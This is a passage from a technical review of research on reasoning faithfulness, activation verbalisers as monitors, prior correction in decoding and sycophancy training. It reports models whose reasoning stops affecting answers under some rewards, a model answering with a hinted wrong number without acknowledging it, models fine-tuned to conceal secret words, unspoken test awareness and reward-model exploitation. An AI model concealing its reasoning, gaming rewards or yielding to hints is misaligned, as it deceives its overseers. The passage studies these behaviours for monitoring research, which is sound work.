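If a reward depends only on the final answer, the written reasoning can come to have no effect on that answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measure the reasoning's effect with the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the reasoning at many points and compare the probability of the model's own answer at each cut with its probability after the full reasoning. CIR is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, averaged over the cuts. If the answer has a probability of 0.90 after the full reasoning, a cut where its probability is 0.20 contributes 0.28 (in natural logarithms), while a cut where it is 0.85 contributes 0.003.

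CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On eight tasks with very low CIR, first training the model on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model brought CIR to about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them. Adding CIR to the reward also raised it, without reducing accuracy on the tasks in training.

Yu, Chen and colleagues got a much worse result on tasks the model had not trained on. They trained Gemma-3-4B on puzzles about family and work relationships and on puzzles that involve filling in number grids, then tested it on five other kinds. Each added reward applied only to correct answers.

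| Training reward | Accuracy on unseen tasks | Average length in tokens | Followed hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.0% | 1,331 | 20.2% |
| Correct answer only | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
| With early answering | 34.2% | 350 | 4.8% |
| With CIR | 34.2% | 316 | 10.7% |
| With added mistakes | 43.0% | 754 | 16.1% |
| With reordered steps (CRoS) | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

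The early-answering reward is the share of five cuts at which the answer changes, which is equivalent to the area over the curve for a single response. Suppose one response reaches the answer halfway through and spends the rest checking it. Cuts at 0, 20 and 40% change the answer and cuts at 60 and 80% don't, so the reward is 0.6. Another response, whose answer can't be predicted until its last line, gets 1.0. The reward is therefore higher for the response that doesn't include checking.

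According to the researchers, this happens because truncation removes information as well as causal influence. An answer can change after a cut because the model was relying on the missing steps, or because so little useful information was left that it had to guess. A model can cause the second kind of change by including less useful information in its reasoning. The measurements fit this explanation. Only 27% of the reasoning from models trained with early answering explicitly derived its answer, and 30% with CIR, compared with 74% with CRoS. The reward for added mistakes caused a different problem, because a model that notices and corrects a planted error keeps its answer and loses the reward. With this reward, the share of responses containing words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%.

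CRoS keeps every step and changes only the order:

score = log P(answer | question, steps in order) − average of log P(answer | question, steps shuffled)

A frozen copy of the original model supplies the probabilities, and the average is over two shuffles. The score is again a log ratio, with shuffled reasoning as the baseline. Unlike the baselines in RLPR and RLP, this one differs between responses to the same question, so it doesn't cancel. Yu, Chen and colleagues rank the correct responses to a question by this score and add between −0.3 and +0.3 to their rewards, so the lowest-ranked correct response still gets 0.7 for its content, while a wrong response gets 0.

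To support their explanation, they inserted a sentence that gave away the answer at different places in the reasoning. The early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the place, while the CRoS score ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because if the first line gives away the answer, the later steps are unnecessary, and if a test measures whether those steps matter, its score should reflect that. Relative to its size, the CRoS score also varied more than the score for added mistakes, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

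Shuffling also removes more than causal influence. It removes the information in the order of the steps, and it produces strange text, which may by itself lower the answer's probability. If a problem requires four independent facts, their order makes no difference, so CRoS would give the reasoning almost no credit even if the answer depended on all four.

The accuracy figures came from 100 questions per unseen task. With 500 per task, the scores were 44.9% for CRoS, 43.6% for the ordinary reward for correct answers only, and 34.3% with early answering. CRoS's advantage over the ordinary reward shrinks to about the size of the sampling error, but early answering still lowers accuracy. The size of this drop depends on the training puzzles. When the model trained on five kinds of game, the scores were 41.0% for CRoS, 40.8% for the ordinary reward and 40.0% with early answering.

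The size of the added reward explains part of the gap for CIR. For the table, the researchers added the raw CIR score at full weight. When they instead ranked the responses and used the smaller weight, as in CRoS, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 39.4%. That recovers about two thirds of the loss compared with the ordinary reward, so truncation itself can explain at most about a third of the loss.

CRoS clearly did best at acknowledging hints, but it also made the model follow them more often. In one example, the model correctly calculated the chance of two heads in six coin flips as 0.234375, then noted that the question's metadata gave 0.24609375 and answered with that wrong number. Its score for sycophancy, here meaning giving in to hints, was 0.218, the highest of all the versions, compared with 0.139 for the ordinary reward and 0.106 before training. If this score is the share of questions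 on which the model switched to the hinted answer, we can roughly estimate that it switched without acknowledging the hint on about 11% of questions with the ordinary reward (0.139 × (1 − 0.188)) and about 14% with CRoS (0.218 × (1 − 0.340)).

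## Do explanations of activations say more than the text already does?

A hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, so researchers also look for such influences in the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. A probe, like those that detected a model's answer before its reasoning began, checks the activations for one thing chosen in advance. An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes activations in words. Its descriptions are hard to check because a language model can write a plausible one without using the activation.

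### Two kinds of verbaliser

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a copy of a target model into an "oracle" that answers questions about the target's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the method adds the target's activations to the oracle's own at those tokens. The roughly one million training examples include questions about the target's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after an activation. In one test, the target had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals.

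A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They score the pair by

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

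The NLAs for Anthropic's Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A description doesn't have to be true to score well. When the target model was reading about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that wasn't in the text.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. Suppose the first model always writes "moon" for "ship" and "ship" for "moon", and the second swaps them back. The rebuilt activation is unchanged, but a human reader gets the wrong word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes like this by rewording descriptions or translating them into French. This lowered the score only slightly, so their NLAs probably don't rely much on such codes.

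### Two baselines

An oracle could answer correctly without revealing anything new about the target. It could recover the text near the activation and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. It could also answer from its own knowledge, perhaps with help from the question. For example, asking whether a model is hiding information about Tiananmen Square suggests the answer.

Each shortcut needs its own baseline. The baseline for text inversion is a model given the text and the question but no activation, and the baseline for the oracle's own knowledge is the oracle given only the question. An NLA has no question to guess from, but it can still fill gaps from its own knowledge.

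The text baseline differs from most of the baselines described so far because it can contain more information than the evidence. The target computes its activations from the text, so for any fact that the text settles, Denamganaï proves that

information in the explanation ≤ information in the activation ≤ information in the text

No verbaliser can beat an ideal reader of the text on facts that depend only on the text. An explanation can add information only about facts that also depend on the target's weights, such as what the target has learned or whether a hint changed its answer.

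### Answering without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied the text baseline to questions that earlier studies had used to test verbalisers, such as which currency a country uses. They tested LIT, which trains its verbaliser, and Patchscopes, which uses an untrained one. Both verbalisers started as copies of the target. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

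| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text and question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst even though it produced one output per layer and got credit if any of them contained the answer.

The researchers then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from Llama's activations, and gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy averaged 64%, compared with 61% for LIT using activations from the same layer. Rebuilding the text could therefore account for LIT's score, though the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way.

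To test for knowledge that isn't in the text, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, then gave the models prompts about those people. When the biographies fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT identified a person's country 72% of the time and the text-only baseline 36%. When they shuffled the facts among the people, these scores fell to 3% and 2%, so LIT had evidently been guessing from the names.

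They also tried the reverse, giving the verbaliser facts about invented people that the target had never learned. LIT still averaged 27% over six attributes, compared with 24% in a similar test where the target knew the facts too, so there is no sign that the target's knowledge helped. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

Karvonen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their own version of the shuffled biographies. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14% accuracy, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalisers, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The prompts contained only a name, so text inversion can't explain these scores. But an untrained verbaliser is a weak baseline, because training may make an oracle better at naming a plausible food or sport. Running the trained oracle without activations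 would be a fairer comparison.

### Text inversion in practice

A 2026 study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the public oracles for the Qwen3 models. More than half of an oracle's training examples ask for nearby tokens, which gives it a lot of practice at text inversion. The researchers therefore designed three tasks where nearby text wouldn't help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all of them:

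- Given activations from an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target wrote it. It kept offering the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.
- The target had switched its answer to please the user, then defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from ordinary reasoning.
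- The target was working on a puzzle with a key fact missing, and the oracle had to identify the problem. The researchers used 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in work on both complete and incomplete puzzles. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions of 53 phrases.

The oracles did better at explaining why a target was about to change course, but an editing experiment suggested that they were mostly repeating nearby words. In one case, the researchers edited the target's reasoning so that it checked 17 × 23 = 391 using the last digit instead of an algebraic identity. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" came just before the tokens the oracle was reading.

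The oracle's own knowledge confounded a test on topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already contained information about Tiananmen and Falun Gong, and its answers sometimes revealed more about them with no activations than with the real ones. The fine-tuning seems to have weakened the censorship.

The oracles did detect some changes that weren't evident from the text. When the researchers slightly altered a target model's activations to make it talk like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing.

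The near-chance result for pleasing the user may be partly an artefact of scoring. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. The original oracle was 50% accurate on their version of the test. But when they ranked cases by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes", the ranking put a pleasing response above an ordinary one 83% of the time. This shows that the oracle picks up something relevant, but not necessarily the target's motive. If the user's opinion was in the prompt, recovering it from the activations might be enough to produce this ranking.

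### Harder questions and explicit inversion

Bauer and colleagues changed the training questions so that text inversion would help less. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing one of the original training sets with these questions raised the average score on AObench, their set of oracle tests, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Using activations from more layers, along with other changes, raised it to 0.435.

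They also recommend checking each test against a model that reads only the text. When the original oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered the same question from the full text. But the oracle had extra fine-tuning, so the gap may not come entirely from the activations. In an early trial, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks as an oracle, with the text in place of the activations, and it did about as well. This comparison matters most, but they consider the trial too uncertain to count as strong evidence.

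*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes text inversion an explicit step. One model rebuilds the text from a single activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the rebuilt text, which anyone can compare with the original. After several rounds of training to favour the reconstructions that worked best, the method scored 0.61 on questions about texts read by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.49 for the best verbaliser that answered directly. It scored 0.62 when the much smaller Qwen3-4B rebuilt the text.

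The same model judged both the training reconstructions and the final answers, so training may have fitted the reconstructions to that model's preferences. Over a quarter of the reconstructions were also highly repetitive. Still, if the aim is to learn what text an activation came from, there seems to be no advantage in having an oracle do the inversion implicitly. The method isn't designed to reveal information in the target model beyond what the text contains.

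### Different secrets under the same text

The cleanest control keeps the text fixed and changes the model. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They described the copies' activations with NLAs trained on the original models. Across whole conversations, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 14 to 27% of positions.

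The prompts were identical for all three copies and contained none of the words. The next table covers only those shared prompts.

| Original model | Copy's own word named | Another copy's word named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

At one token of a prompt asking for the secret word, the NLA described trivia about the moon for the first copy of Gemma-3-12B, word associations for "ship" for the second, and snow and ice vocabulary for the third.

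Neither text inversion nor the NLA's own knowledge can explain this, because the text and the NLA's weights were the same for all three copies. Only the activations differed, so the difference between the two columns must come from the copies' fine-tuning. But fine-tuning a model on a single secret may leave an unusually strong trace, so other hidden knowledge could be harder to find. The descriptions also show only that the word was present in the activations, not what the model was doing with it.

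### What explanations miss

Verbalisers can also fail to report something that is in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words and trained an oracle on each copy's activations. One might expect each oracle to become an expert on its own copy. For copies trained only to give hints about their word, the results were:

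| Oracle's training | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| On the original model | 94% |
| On a copy with a different secret | 71% |
| On a copy with the same secret | 35% |

A probe could still identify the secret word inside the oracle, and removing the oracle's fine-tuning from a few middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. The oracle probably learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present in all the training activations and so never helped it choose between answers. In effect, training subtracted a constant background that included the word. All the oracles did worse on copies that had also learned to refuse direct questions, and the differences between them were smaller.

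Denamganaï measured how much detail is lost between a conversation and its NLA description. For each conversation, a model wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. A judging model then ranked the accounts using either the transcript or the NLA's description. Some true accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so the score subtracts the result with descriptions or transcripts from other conversations:

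gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (1 − score with shuffled evidence)

The gain was 92 to 100% with the transcript, but 12% with descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25% with descriptions of Gemma-3-12B's. If the shuffled score is 0.60, a gain of 12% means the true account ranks above a false one about 65% of the time. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

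The transcript is enough to answer questions about facts it settles, so Denamganaï also tested one it doesn't settle, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the target's answer. Denamganaï determined this by rerunning the target without the hint. A probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and an activation oracle given one general request did little better. Information like this would justify reading activations in addition to the text, but in this test a simple probe detected it better than either the descriptions or the oracle.

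### Detectors that don't need the document

Probes can take shortcuts too. Some researchers use them to detect hallucinations, here meaning answers unsupported by the documents the model was given. The model reads a finished answer, and the probe predicts from the model's activations whether the answer is unsupported. In principle, this requires comparing the answer with the documents.

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura tested this by having the model read the answer alone, the question and answer, or the question, answer and documents. On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, the probe scored 0.97 out of 1 when the model read all three. With the answer alone, the probe achieved 80.6% of that improvement over the baseline. If the baseline were 0.50, that would be a score of about 0.88.

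The shortcut was even stronger on a test where Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the false answers. The answer alone worked nearly as well as the full input, presumably because the generated answers had a recognisable style, as did the hypotheses that language models wrote for inference tests. The shortcut was much weaker on TruthfulQA, whose answers people wrote. A high score on a test with generated answers therefore doesn't show that a detector checks the documents. It may have learned to recognise one model's false answers, and could miss another's. On PHANTOM, the remaining fifth of the improvement suggests that the probe makes some use of the question or documents.

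### When a matching explanation is still useful

An explanation can be true even if someone could have guessed it from the text. If a target is reading about a Korean dynasty, "Korean history" is an obvious description of its activations and probably a correct one. Bauer and colleagues point out that even an oracle that never beat a text reader could show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, though it wouldn't be a better monitor than the text reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their main tests, and they use those tests to compare NLAs with one another.

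Guessing from the text alone can't always test a claim about what the model believes. A person can read a transcript and conclude that it comes from a safety test, but that doesn't show whether the model noticed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 sets of test transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. In seven of them, NLA descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, although it never wrote this down. Someone reading the text might well have flagged the same transcripts, but that wouldn't count against the descriptions. A better check is to change what the model probably believes. When the researchers pushed its activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected. This supports the descriptions, although the push may also have changed the text the model wrote.

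An explanation can also give researchers a lead to check by other means, even if a reader could have guessed its content from the text. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the message reached the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

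For some purposes, it may not matter that an explanation comes from the verbaliser's own knowledge. In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models described in a fictional research paper. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of this behaviour without access to the training data. The NLA started as a copy of that model, so it had absorbed the same material, and some of its descriptions may have come from its own weights instead of the activations. An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned can still use such a description, because the copy learned the same things. But the description would be poor evidence that the model was thinking about the paper when it wrote a particular reply.

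## When does subtracting the prior remove knowledge rather than bias?

In the example with three possible answers, the model's probability for A fell from 0.70 to 0.50 when it saw the evidence, and subtracting enough of the prior made the model pick B instead. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common each answer really is.

If the 0.70 is a sound base rate, A is right half the time when this evidence turns up and B is right 40% of the time, so choosing B costs ten points of accuracy. If the three answers are in fact equally common, the correct probabilities are 0.19, 0.54 and 0.27, and choosing B gains 35 points. (DeFacto's extra penalty for correct answers given without the evidence only makes sense if the prior is never knowledge.)

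### Replacing the prior

Most real cases lie somewhere between these two, and one rule covers them all. Dividing the model's probabilities by its prior leaves only the weight of the evidence, as Bayes' rule showed earlier. Multiplying by the true frequency of each answer then gives the probability one wants:

corrected P(y | e) ∝ model's P(y | e) × true frequency of y / model's prior for y

The rule changes nothing if the model's prior matches the true frequencies, and it reduces to the plain ratio if all answers are equally common. If A is the correct answer 60% of the time, B 25% and C 15%, the corrected probabilities are 0.40, 0.46 and 0.14, so B is narrowly the most likely.

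The evidence is 2.8 times as likely under B as under A, so A is the better choice as long as it is more than 2.8 times as common as B. In the model's prior, A is 3.5 times as common. If that ratio is too high by more than a quarter, B is the right answer, so a rough estimate of the true frequencies may not be enough to choose between them.

Menon and colleagues analysed this correction in 2020, under the name logit adjustment, for classifiers trained on many examples of a few classes and hardly any of the rest. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the usual version, which subtracts the log of each class's training frequency from its score. This suits a test with equal numbers of every class. According to *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), Hong and colleagues generalised it by replacing the training frequencies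 with any desired set.

The correction works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the data it trained on, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts* stresses. Examples of each class must also look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this tends to fail for rare classes, because a handful of training examples can't represent the variety that turns up later. The correction also requires the class frequencies in use, which the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) describes as usually unavailable.

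The rule is also harder to apply to language models. We can count the labels in a classifier's training data, but a language model's prior has to come from a second run, with all the problems of choosing a no-evidence baseline. Nobody has a table of true frequencies for open-ended answers either, so the rule is most practical for short lists of options. It suits the POPE questions about objects in pictures, because half the correct answers are "yes". Bendre and colleagues made a correction of this kind by adding a single number to the log odds of "yes", and it worked better than subtracting the model's output for a blurred picture.

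### A wrong prior or weak evidence

A model with a sound prior can also go wrong by giving the evidence too little weight. If it gives the evidence half the proper weight, context-aware decoding with α = 1 corrects this by doubling that weight.

The next table shows the correct probabilities for A, B and C under each combination of faults. The model's probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 in every case.

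| | Model's prior is right | Answers are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence has its proper weight | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.19, 0.54, 0.27 |
| Evidence has half its proper weight | 0.28, 0.64, 0.08 | 0.09, 0.73, 0.18 |

Context-aware decoding with α = 1 always gives the lower-left figures. It picks the right answer in three of the four cases, but its success in the right-hand column is partly luck, because it ranks A well above C there even though C is more likely.

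Telling the faults apart requires a set of questions with known answers. Comparing the no-evidence run with the true frequencies tests the prior, while measuring how far the probabilities move when the evidence is added tests the weight.

An experiment by Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, shows why the distinction matters. They gave Llama2-7B questions with a context that contained the answer, and split the questions by whether the model's own knowledge already agreed with the context. They compared context-aware decoding with a method that doesn't subtract the prior, but instead finds the layer whose activations reveal most about the context's answer and multiplies those activations by five.

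| Method | Model's knowledge didn't agree | Model's knowledge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 42.5% | 90.9% |
| Context-aware decoding | 57.9% | 79.5% |
| Amplified layer | 69.6% | 91.3% |

Subtraction raised the score by 15.4 points in the first group and lowered it by 11.4 in the second. The total score rose because the first group made up about three quarters of the questions. With the same gains and losses, the total would have fallen if the model had already known more than about 57% of the facts.

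Amplifying the layer avoided the loss, which suggests that the main problem was weak evidence rather than a bad prior. Yuan and colleagues chose the layer using 500 labelled questions, though a version without labels picked the same layer for this model. They always counted the context's answer as correct, so the experiment can't show how either method handles a false document.

### When the document is wrong

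Jiang and colleagues tested false documents directly, again using τ for the number of times the document counts (1 is ordinary decoding). They distinguish three states:

- Correction: the prior is wrong and the document is right.
- Resistance: the prior is right and the document is wrong.
- Agreement: both are right.

For any pair of answers, there is at most one value of τ at which the preference reverses. Let m be the log odds of one answer over the other without the document, and d the log odds with it. The reversal threshold is

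τ* = m / (m − d)

Suppose a model favours the wrong answer by four to one without the document, and the right answer by four to one with it. The model switches to the right answer once τ passes 0.5, so ordinary decoding (τ = 1) already gets it right. In the resistance state the odds are reversed, so the model has switched to the wrong answer by τ = 1, and a higher τ only makes it more certain. No fixed τ works for both, because the first case needs a value above 0.5 and the second needs one below it.

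In the example, A leads B by 3.5 to 1 without the evidence and by 1.25 to 1 with it. This gives m = 1.25, d = 0.22 and a threshold of about 1.22, which matches the α of 0.22 at which context-aware decoding switched to B. If A is correct, the example belongs to the agreement state, and modest subtraction turns a right answer into a wrong one. In their proof, Jiang and colleagues write that such reversals lie "far" above 1, but the formula doesn't imply that, since the threshold is only 1.25 whenever a document removes four fifths of the correct answer's lead in log odds.

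If B is correct, the example fits none of the theory's three cases, because the evidence supports B but the model still answers A after reading it. The analysis of the correction state assumes the model answers correctly once it has the document, so it leaves out the failure that context-aware decoding was meant to fix, as in the World Cup example. In this situation the threshold is above 1, and some subtraction is needed.

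### A benchmark for each model

One model may have learned a fact that another hasn't, so Jiang and colleagues sorted the questions separately for each model. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, and wrote three versions of a question about each. They classed a fact as known if the model reliably answered all three versions correctly without a document, and as unknown if it missed all three. They dropped the rest. Each fact comes with a true document and an altered one that replaces the answer with a similar name, for example naming John Adams as the first president of the United States. The final test has 400 questions about known facts and 400 about unknown ones.

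They also propose a decoding method, adaptive regime routing, that can raise or lower τ at each token. A gate compares the highest probability in the run with the document to the highest in the run without it. A second quantity, s, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs, scaled to a maximum of 1.

τ = 1 + s if the document raised the highest probability, and 1 − s otherwise

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

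| Model | Correction, ordinary | Correction, adaptive | Resistance, no document | Resistance, ordinary | Resistance, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 4.5 | 33.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 5.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 85.8 | 74.3 | 1.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 | 84.3 | 94.3 | 1.8 | 17.0 |

When the document was false, ordinary decoding gave the correct answer less than 6% of the time, and context-aware decoding less than 1%. The adaptive method gave it 16% to 33% of the time, a large improvement that still left most of the models' knowledge unused. Three of the four models also lost 2 to 4 points in the correction state, although Jiang and colleagues describe the gain as coming without such a loss.

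Their overall score averages the three states, and the prior is right in two of them by construction. This is generous to any method that leans on the prior. With Llama3-8B, the adaptive method averaged 61.7%, but ignoring every document would have scored 61.5%. With Llama2-13B the figures were 64.9% and 62.8%. (The other two models did much worse without documents.)

In practice, the effect depends on how often the documents are false. On Natural Questions, where the documents are correct, the adaptive method raised Llama3-8B's score from 31.6% to 36.4% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 60.4% to 48.4%. Results were also mixed for instruction-tuned models. The average over the three states rose by about 6 points for Llama 3 and Mistral but fell from 50.2% to 44.2% for Llama 2. Llama 2 lost 17.8 points in the correction state and gained 10.5 in the resistance state.

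### How the gate goes wrong

The gate measures confidence, which is only loosely related to being right. In the example with three answers, the highest probability falls from 0.70 to 0.50 and s is about 0.04, so τ is 0.96 and A stays ahead with 0.51. This is the right result if the 0.70 reflects knowledge, but if the model favours A because it is listed first, the gate still keeps A ahead and preserves the bias.

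A false document can also make a model more confident than its correct memory did. Jiang and colleagues pair a question about the capital of France with a document that names Lyon. Suppose the model assigns Paris a probability of 0.90 and Lyon 0.10 without the document. If the document raises Lyon to 0.89, the gate moves τ down to 0.48 and Paris wins with 53%. If the document raises Lyon to 0.91, the gate moves τ up to 1.55 and Lyon gets 99%. The method reacts most strongly where the two sources conflict most, and a tiny difference in confidence determines whether τ goes up or down.

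Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains in the resistance state more to the gate's choice of direction than to the formula for s. In their test on Qwen2.5-7B, however, most of the overall gain depended on varying the strength. Ordinary decoding averaged 58.8% over the three states, the gate with a fixed strength of 0.5 averaged 59.9%, and the full method averaged 63.3%.

Neither quantity contains information about the document's source, so the gate can't check who published the claim that Lyon is the capital of France, the way a person would.

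### Discounting a biased model in training

Researchers can also remove a prior during training. Hypothesis-only baselines show that certain words predict the label in inference tests, but researchers can't simply delete those words, because a model needs "nobody" to judge a sentence that contains it. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) makes this point about features that are essential to the task and "cannot simply be ignored". Product-of-experts training keeps the whole input but gives the main model little reward for predictions a biased model can already make.

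The researchers first train the biased model, for example on the hypotheses alone, and freeze it. They then train the main model on the full pairs, but compute the loss from the product of the two models' probabilities:

p_combined(y) ∝ p_biased(y) × p_main(y)

When training is over, they discard the biased model and use the main one alone.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is outside". The biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model still gives all three labels equal probability. If contradiction is correct, the combined loss is only 0.11, compared with 1.10 in ordinary training, and the main model learns little from the pair. If the premise describes an empty street and the correct label is entailment, the combined loss is 3.00. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs where the give-away predicts the wrong label.

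If training succeeds completely, the combined probabilities match the true ones, so the main model's own output is the familiar ratio of the true probability to the biased model's. By the prior-correction rule, this is the right output for an altered test in which the give-away words no longer predict anything. On an ordinary test, "nobody" still usually means contradiction, and the main model should lose some accuracy because it no longer uses that clue.

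The published results broadly fit this. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* reports better results than an earlier method on VQA-CP, a set of picture questions whose most common answers differ between training and test. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

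That second result is weak evidence for product-of-experts training, because Mathew divides each item's weight by the biased model's confidence raised to the power 1.5 instead of multiplying probabilities. This gives less weight to every item on which the biased model is confident, including the pair about the empty street, which the model would learn most from under a true product. The paper also gives two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. Only the second is compatible with the agreement figures, since a model with 89.1% accuracy must agree with one with 57.7% accuracy on at least 46.8% of items. If the biased model's accuracy is 45.8%, a perfect model would agree with it on 45.8% of items, so there were only about four points of excess agreement to remove.

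### When the added input is a user's opinion

Sycophancy is the opposite of the problem discussed so far, in which a model relies too much on its prior. When a user mentions a mistaken belief, a sycophantic model abandons an answer it would otherwise have got right. In this case, the output to imitate is the one the model gives without seeing the user's belief.

Consistency training does this directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, then added a line to each question in which the user prefers a wrong option. They trained the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt. A second version instead trains the model's activations on the altered prompt to match those on the original, over the ending that both prompts share.

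With the first version, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 86.0% to 89.2% and lost about a point on MMLU. Taking the target answers from the model itself matters. Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead lowered its rate of avoiding the user's wrong answer from 86.0% to 81.4%, and its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

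These scores can also count cases where the model would have picked the user's wrong answer anyway. For the small Gemma 2 2B, the researchers replaced the activations for the altered prompt with those for the original, which removes nearly all of the opinion's influence. The model still chose the user's answer 14% of the time. The user is also wrong in every test question, so a model that avoids whatever the user suggests would score as well as one that ignores the suggestion.

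Irpan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes the original answer is good and that it may teach a model to ignore too much. Their work on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, shows signs of the second problem. The same training cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also reduced the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that Gemini answered from 98.1% to 73.1%.

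### Opinions as evidence

A user's opinion is often evidence about the right answer. Take the model that gives A 0.70, B 0.20 and C 0.10, and suppose the user says B. If such users are right 60% of the time and otherwise pick either wrong answer equally often, B should rise to 0.43 and A should fall to 0.50. If they are right 80% of the time, B should become the most likely answer, at 0.67. Consistency training aims to leave A at 0.70 whoever the user is, which is correct only if users do no better than picking at random.

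Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy mostly comes from giving weak evidence too much weight. In their tests, models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and they did so more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Telling the models that the user would see their answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. One would expect a larger difference if the models were simply trying to please the user.

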